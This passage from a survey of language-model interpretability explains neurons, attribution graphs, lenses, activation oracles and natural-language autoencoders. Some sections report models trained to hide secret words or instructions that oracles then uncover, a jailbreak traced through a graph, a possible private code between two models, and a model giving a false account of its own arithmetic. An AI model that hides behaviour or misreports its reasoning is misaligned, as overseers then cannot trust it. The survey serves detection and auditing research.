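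According to the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many about syntax or individual words. The researchers therefore trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole message. In one test exchange, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. Averaging might suit characteristics that show across a whole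 message, such as language proficiency, though the researchers did not test this.

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer have completely decomposing a model as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, and recommended trying prompting, probes and steering before more elaborate methods. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved towards monitoring models and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour.

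### The return of the neuron

All this work assumed that individual neurons were too hard to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had co-written some of the early papers on polysemantic neurons. When he retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. In smaller versions, neurons stood for broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that they would combine unrelated concepts.

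Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. About 7% of poles have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. He thinks most poles that seem to mix unrelated things developed gradually. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

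*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a stricter test, removing a neuron and replacing its strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

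*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's Fellows programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, and an automatic description of them does not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate the vectors into words, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

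Other results are less favourable. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept also responded to other concepts, although different concepts tended to produce different ranges of values. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that Goodfire's results depend on the prompts, while a major reason for studying models is to anticipate how they will behave in unfamiliar situations.

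The number of neurons is also a problem, because even if every neuron had a clear label, each token would involve far too many labels for anyone to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, or about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token at the one layer it covered, though it lost much more information.

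The neuron studies weaken the idea, part of the superposition account, that models pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they have run out of neurons. They do not show that concepts have non-overlapping directions in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 of the vectors they write can be at right angles to one another. Unless the model has very few distinct concepts, some of their directions must overlap in the stream, even if every neuron has a single meaning. This overlap still affects most probes and many SAEs, because they read the residual stream.

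Neurons do have a practical advantage, because using them requires no dictionary or labelled data. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons were also better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

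## Attribution graphs: tracing single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of active features shows which concepts a model represents at a token, but not how one concept leads to another or to the answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following those steps. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features contributed to one output token and how they affected each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model.

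### From a model to a graph

MLPs make it hard to trace effects between SAE features. Because an MLP is non-linear, the effect of one feature on a later one depends on everything else that is active. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced the MLPs with a transcoder, which imitates them by way of sparse features. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there are

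f_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ h_ℓ)

where JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ f₁ + W_2→ℓ f₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ f_ℓ

where each W is a learned matrix. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for using features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs simpler, because models often strengthen the same feature over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

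The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They add error terms equal to the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs, and they fix the attention weights and layer normalisation scaling factors at their values in the original run. The adjusted model then matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. Because the adjustments guarantee this match, it does not show that the two models work in the same way.

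Fixing these values also makes the direct effects between features linear. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is

effect(s → t) = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_s→t adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. All the effects on t add up to its total input. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for capitals, 0.5 from features for Dallas and 1.5 from error terms. Its total input is 7, of which the researchers can trace 5.5 further back. The remaining 1.5 is a dead end, because error terms have no inputs in the graph.

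Even a short prompt can produce millions of effects. Software scores each node by its total influence on the output over paths of every length, then removes the weakest nodes. The score uses the same kind of matrix sum that Walker and Ewetz used for reasoning steps. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features by reading passages that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

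### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both in the graph:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals.
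- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, and also raise the score of "Austin" directly.
- "Dallas" features have a direct connection to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on Haiku itself by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

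The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found "California" features in the equivalent place in the graph. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places other than US states sometimes needed stronger activation.

Some of these tests were almost certain to succeed, because the graph already measures the direct effect of "Dallas" on "Texas", and with attention fixed, suppressing "Dallas" should weaken "Texas". The effects further along the chain and on the final answer are real tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the graph primarily explains the replacement model, and explains Haiku only if the replacement is faithful. The swap partly answers this objection, because Haiku itself produced "Sacramento".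 It is good evidence that a step representing the state can determine the answer to this prompt, but it doesn't show how much the direct link from "Dallas" contributes when nobody intervenes.

### Rhymes, sums and unknown people

In another test, Haiku had to follow a line ending in "grab it" with one that rhymed. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model end the line with "habit" instead and change the words leading up to it. Steering at other tokens had no effect.

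Lindsey and colleagues then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may lack features for some words.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contains two main pathways. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other looks up its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation is plausible but doesn't match the pathways in the graph.

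Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing those for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, so the account is better at predicting which part of the answer will change than what the new digit will be.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it has no record of him. The graph suggests that declining is the default. Features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. Activating the "known" features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport.

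The same circuit may explain some false answers. Haiku attributed a famous paper to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who did not write it. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make it decline to answer the question about Jordan, and many interventions worked only at activations far above normal. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

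### How much the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model without error terms by comparing its most likely next token with the original model's. For an 18-layer research model, the two agreed on 50% of tokens. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

Barez and colleagues still gave this figure in their November 2026 survey, but it does not hold every time the method is used. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the prompts it studied. Researchers therefore need to check agreement on their own model and prompts.

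The transcoder's average error in reproducing MLP outputs was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of a graph depends on error terms. In an example from the 18-layer model, the completeness score was 0.80, meaning that 80% of the inputs to the nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output, came from features or prompt tokens. The replacement score, the share of influence on the output that they could trace all the way back to the prompt, was 0.61. It is lower because losses compound along a path. If each of two steps retains 80%, the path retains 64%. With separate transcoders for each layer, the same prompt had a completeness score of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37.

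High scores would not prove that the graph describes the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features in the original. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes to the original model and to the adjusted replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Claims about long chains of features are therefore less certain than claims about neighbouring features.

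Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal judgement of their own method. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Attention and long prompts

Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph shows what information attention heads moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph connected the earlier "Sally" to the output but left out how an induction head found that word. Similarly, when Haiku chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer to features active just after "(B)" but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

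Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this in July 2025. Queries and keys come from activations, which are roughly sums of features, so an attention score is roughly a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (W_Q d_i) · (W_K e_j)

Here a_i and d_i are the activations and directions of features at the current token, b_j and e_j are those at the earlier token, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. In the Aunt Sally example, an important pair would be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". Kamath and colleagues added such interactions to attribution graphs. The drawback is the number of pairs. With 200 active features at each token, there are 40,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens, and several heads may contribute to the same result.

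Longer prompts also produce larger graphs, and unusual text increases the error terms. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reduces the size of the problem by building graphs from features of whole messages instead of single tokens. Its test used a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) with 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction, and eight questions that each called for one of those instructions. For every question, the relevant paragraph had a larger share of the attribution than it did for a neutral question. This was a fairly easy test, because the instructions were distinct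 and the relevant paragraph's share only had to rise, not be the largest.

### Open tools and automatic labels

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for making attribution graphs of open models, with a website, Neuronpedia, for exploring them. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath later reviewed the results with colleagues from five organisations. By then people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. EleutherAI and Goodfire had written their own versions of the method, and Goodfire had used its own to study how GPT-2 computes whether one year is later than another. The replications reproduced many of the original findings, though small models had less interesting behaviour to study, and some parts of the graphs remained uninterpretable.

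Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that one for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would need about 3,800 hours on an H100, a graphics processor widely used in AI. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library that makes such training easier to scale. In a talk about the library, *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse reported fitting 1.5 million features for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on eight processors. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a Gemma 3 model that also takes images, using a separate transcoder for each layer, but human experts still had to work out the final circuits.

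Labelling features by hand is slow and can go wrong. Working from ordinary text, Ameisen and colleagues labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it was actually for "6 + 9". They discovered the mistake only because they could test arithmetic features on every two-digit sum. A feature related to refusals can't be tested exhaustively in this way.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *ADAG*. Their system describes each feature by what affects it and what it affects, then groups features with similar profiles. Language models then label each group and score the labels, much as they do for SAE features. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the system found groups responsible for a jailbreak that elicits harmful advice, and steering these groups changed the model's behaviour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) and *LLMs Can Annotate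 Attribution Graphs* (2026) propose other ways to automate this work.

### When the transcoder skips a step

A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs by a different route. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network built to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer compares the inputs in each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. It went straight from the inputs to the answer, so its graph would omit the intermediate step. Separate transcoders for each layer kept both steps. The likely reason is that the penalty in training makes it expensive to activate another feature but cheap to let an active one write to more layers. Anthropic had published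 its own toy model of unfaithful transcoders in July 2025.

The two kinds of transcoder also produced conflicting graphs for a real model, Gemma 2 2B, when it recited the text of a common software licence. The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The layer-by-layer graph included general features for lists of verbs, with memorisation as a correction. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the comparison cannot show which graph is right.

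This bias removes steps, so it is unlikely to have created the "Texas" step in the Dallas graph, but it might have exaggerated the direct link from Dallas to Austin. More generally, when a cross-layer graph lacks an intermediate step, that is weak evidence that the model skips it.

Graphs can also miss how features fit together. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, but the graphs for addition show lookup features instead. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath explain in their joint review that transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so they can "shatter" a structure like the helix into pieces.

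### From one prompt to a general claim

The joint review compares attribution graphs to "execution traces", records of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. To support a broader claim, researchers have to show that the same features play the same role in other cases.

Some evidence suggests that Haiku reuses its addition features in different contexts. The feature for "6 + 9" was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which it could find by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

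Features are often too specific for such comparisons, though. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Two graphs may therefore share few features even if the model uses much the same mechanism for both prompts.

Statistics over many texts can support a general claim better than a single graph. Lindsey and colleagues found that features in Haiku's middle layers often respond to the same meaning in English, French and Chinese. Jin and Harrasse tested a similar idea on four GPT-2 models trained on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They measured how evenly each transcoder feature responded to the languages over 1,000 sentences. Features in the middle layers were the most widely shared across languages in all four models and in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but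 not in a model with only four layers.

Single graphs have also shown models inferring things about a person. In August 2025 Anthropic published a short study of how a persona changes Haiku's answers. When told it was a preschool student, the model said it did not know the square root of 27, but it answered correctly when told it was a graduate student. In the graph, "preschool student" activated features for young children, then features for role-playing as a child, then "I don't know" features. The prompt did not mention an age. When the researchers gave the model no persona, strengthened one of the child features and asked its age, it answered "I'm 5 years old!" They presented this as a preliminary result from one graph.

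Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check. Features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt did not name it. Suppressing these features made the model ask about a symptom of a different condition.

In both cases, the prompt described the person explicitly, and the researchers traced back from a word in the answer. In the first, the person was a character that the model was playing, not the user. The joint review suggests tracing back from a probe's score instead of an output token, which may be more useful for judgements that do not appear in the model's output. With a reliable probe for proficiency, such a graph could show which parts of a conversation affected the score.

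## Turning activations into words: lenses, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders

An attribution graph is a diagram that the researcher still has to label, whereas other methods translate an activation directly into words. The simplest uses one matrix multiplication to produce a ranked list of tokens, and the most elaborate uses a second language model to write several paragraphs. Longer descriptions can express more, but they can also contain more false claims.

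### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It takes an activation from an earlier layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the unembedding matrix, which normally turns the final activation into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers may store the same concept in a different direction, in which case the readout is mostly noise.

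In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a correction for this, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final activation changes when one number in an earlier activation changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers at Anthropic calculated

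J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 passages of text, every token position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. The readout is

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the unembedding matrix scores "the" by the first and "spider" by the second. A middle layer stores "spider" as (2, 0). Later layers usually add the first number to the second and then shrink the first to a fifth of its size. The logit lens reads the activation as "the", which scores 2 against 0 for "spider". The Jacobian turns (2, 0) into (0.4, 2), so "spider" scores higher.

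The slopes from a single prompt combine a general tendency to say a word with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over many passages keeps the general tendency. The readout therefore lists the words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later, not everything the model represents.

An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a map for each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output best, but this is a drawback when the aim is to see the intermediate steps. On a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, whereas the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars", but in earlier layers it produced only fragments such as "valea".

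To test whether the model uses the words in the readout, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how far the activation pointed along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

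Swaps of the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. This counts against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". The models are commercial, but the tasks are toy ones, with a one-word intermediate step and a one-word answer.

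The researchers also built a direction for each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens. They split each direction into a combination of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the lens part at its original values, the rate fell to 6%.

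### What a lens leaves out

A word can appear in the readout without affecting the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout for both tasks.

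The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared when the model was asked how long the lines were. So a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model lacks the information, particularly for routine adjustments that it never has to name.

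The lens also has more ordinary limits. Its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the network, and some from later layers make no sense to a human reader. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate. Each entry is a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words.

Researchers soon began to work on these problems. The R-lens changes how the slopes are calculated and gives better readouts in early layers. In October 2026 Anthropic described the J++ lens, which adopts that change and sorts the activations at each layer into clusters. It fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. In preliminary tests it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

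Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use lens readouts to identify concepts of more than one token. Their method asks the model to complete tokens from the readout, given the prompt, to produce candidate concepts. For example, on a prompt that defines an event horizon, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, which led to the candidate "black hole". The method then derives a direction for each candidate and scores how well it matches the original activation. Across five open models, the intended concept reached the top ten on 36.6% of 2,400 prompts with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidates by hand, the figures rose to between 80% and 99%, so most failures occurred because the method had not proposed the right concept.

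### Activation oracles

Instead of a list of words, a researcher may want an answer to a particular question, such as whether the model believes a statement. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by adding a small set of trainable parameters to a copy of the target, the model under study. They use it in three steps:

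1. Run the target model on some text and save the activations of one or more tokens at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved activation to the activation at the matching placeholder, and let the oracle write its answer.

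The addition follows the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the saved one and ‖ ‖ means length. If h has length 50 and v has length 200, v shrinks to 50 before the addition. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the saved activation but not its size.

The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle had to answer questions about a system prompt, such as what tone the assistant was supposed to adopt. The second kind turned seven existing classification tasks into yes-or-no questions. In the third, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the saved activations. This task needs no labels and can use any text. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, training took only ten hours on one H100 processor.

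Every correct answer in training was in the text that the target model had read or was about to read. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on information missing from that text. They used copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The margin was smaller on another task, which involved secret instructions in an encoded form, at 59% against 52%. Across four tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier interpretability method, and on three of the four they also matched or beat methods that only prompt the target model.

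The oracle did worse on other tests. In one, the researchers trained open models on biographies of invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence with only a person's name. It correctly answered about 14% of questions about details such as favourite foods and sports, while the models themselves scored over 80% when asked directly. All the hidden behaviours came from narrow extra training, which probably leaves a clearer trace than anything a model picks up in ordinary use.

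### Blind spots, false confidence and wording

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles trained on a model's own activations were worse at reading that model than oracles trained on other models. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on each copy. In the setting with the largest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word scored 71%, and those trained on a model with the same hidden word scored 35%. The "leaf" oracle could still find "moon", even in a model that was hiding both words.

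A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could identify the word, so the information had reached the oracle. Removing the oracle's extra training from a group of middle layers restored much of the lost performance. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training and never helped to tell one answer from another. If so, a similar oracle could miss a trait that most of its training conversations share. The differences were smaller with models that had also learned to refuse direct requests for the secret, and the study covers only one base model.

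An oracle's answers also don't indicate how likely they are to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways to estimate this, using four oracles and the secret-word task with 20 possible words. It tested asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, repeating the question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up, and scoring each of the 20 words directly. The AUROC in the table shows how well each confidence measure separates correct answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

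| Oracle's base model | Correct, free answer | Correct, 20 words scored | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, 20 words scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

*Figures from Torrielli and colleagues.*

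The oracles' stated confidence was useless as a guide to whether they were right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was more confident when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers was a much better guide, and scoring the candidate words directly was the best. Direct scoring also raised the number of correct answers, because most wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password" given in place of the real one. But it requires a list of possible answers, which an investigator looking for something unexpected does not have.

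Scores also depend on how the question is phrased. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings moved scores by about 10% in either direction. One rewording replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. A difference of a few points between two oracles, or two groups of users, could easily come from the wording alone.

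Some of this comes from the training data. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that the original questions often asked for details an activation may not contain, which trains an oracle to guess. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write questions about the second half that could not be answered from the first half's text but might be from its activations. This and several smaller changes raised the overall score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The improved oracles still frequently invent things. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy on the secret-word task from 46.6% to 94.3%, but discarded four answers in five.

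Bauer and colleagues also warn about a confound they call text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and then infer its answer from that text. A correct answer therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model under study had drawn the same conclusion.

### Natural-language autoencoders

To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers. The natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, avoids this requirement. A language model describes an activation in text, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it.

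Both models start as copies of the target. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and software replaces its starting list of numbers with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its activation at the last token into the estimate ĥ. Training tries to reduce

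loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

over many activations h, all rescaled to length 1, and many sampled descriptions. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time gives 0, as with R².

The loss does not require z to be readable, and an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the cut. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

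The second stage needs no summaries. The reconstructor continues to learn by ordinary regression. The verbalizer's output is a series of separate word choices, which gradients can't pass through, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the reconstruction error as its reward. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. If their errors are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. An additional penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from its starting point. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

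The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle have developed a private code. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE rose. To check the finished NLAs, the researchers shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased them or translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. These changes would have destroyed a code hidden in word order or unusual phrasing. The writing quality did decline during training.

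Descriptions also became more informative, judging by five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, including one on traits of the user. Some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% after the warm start to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing stages of training but don't show that NLAs find anything the text does not reveal.

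NLAs also need far more computation than a lens. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### From rabbit to mouse

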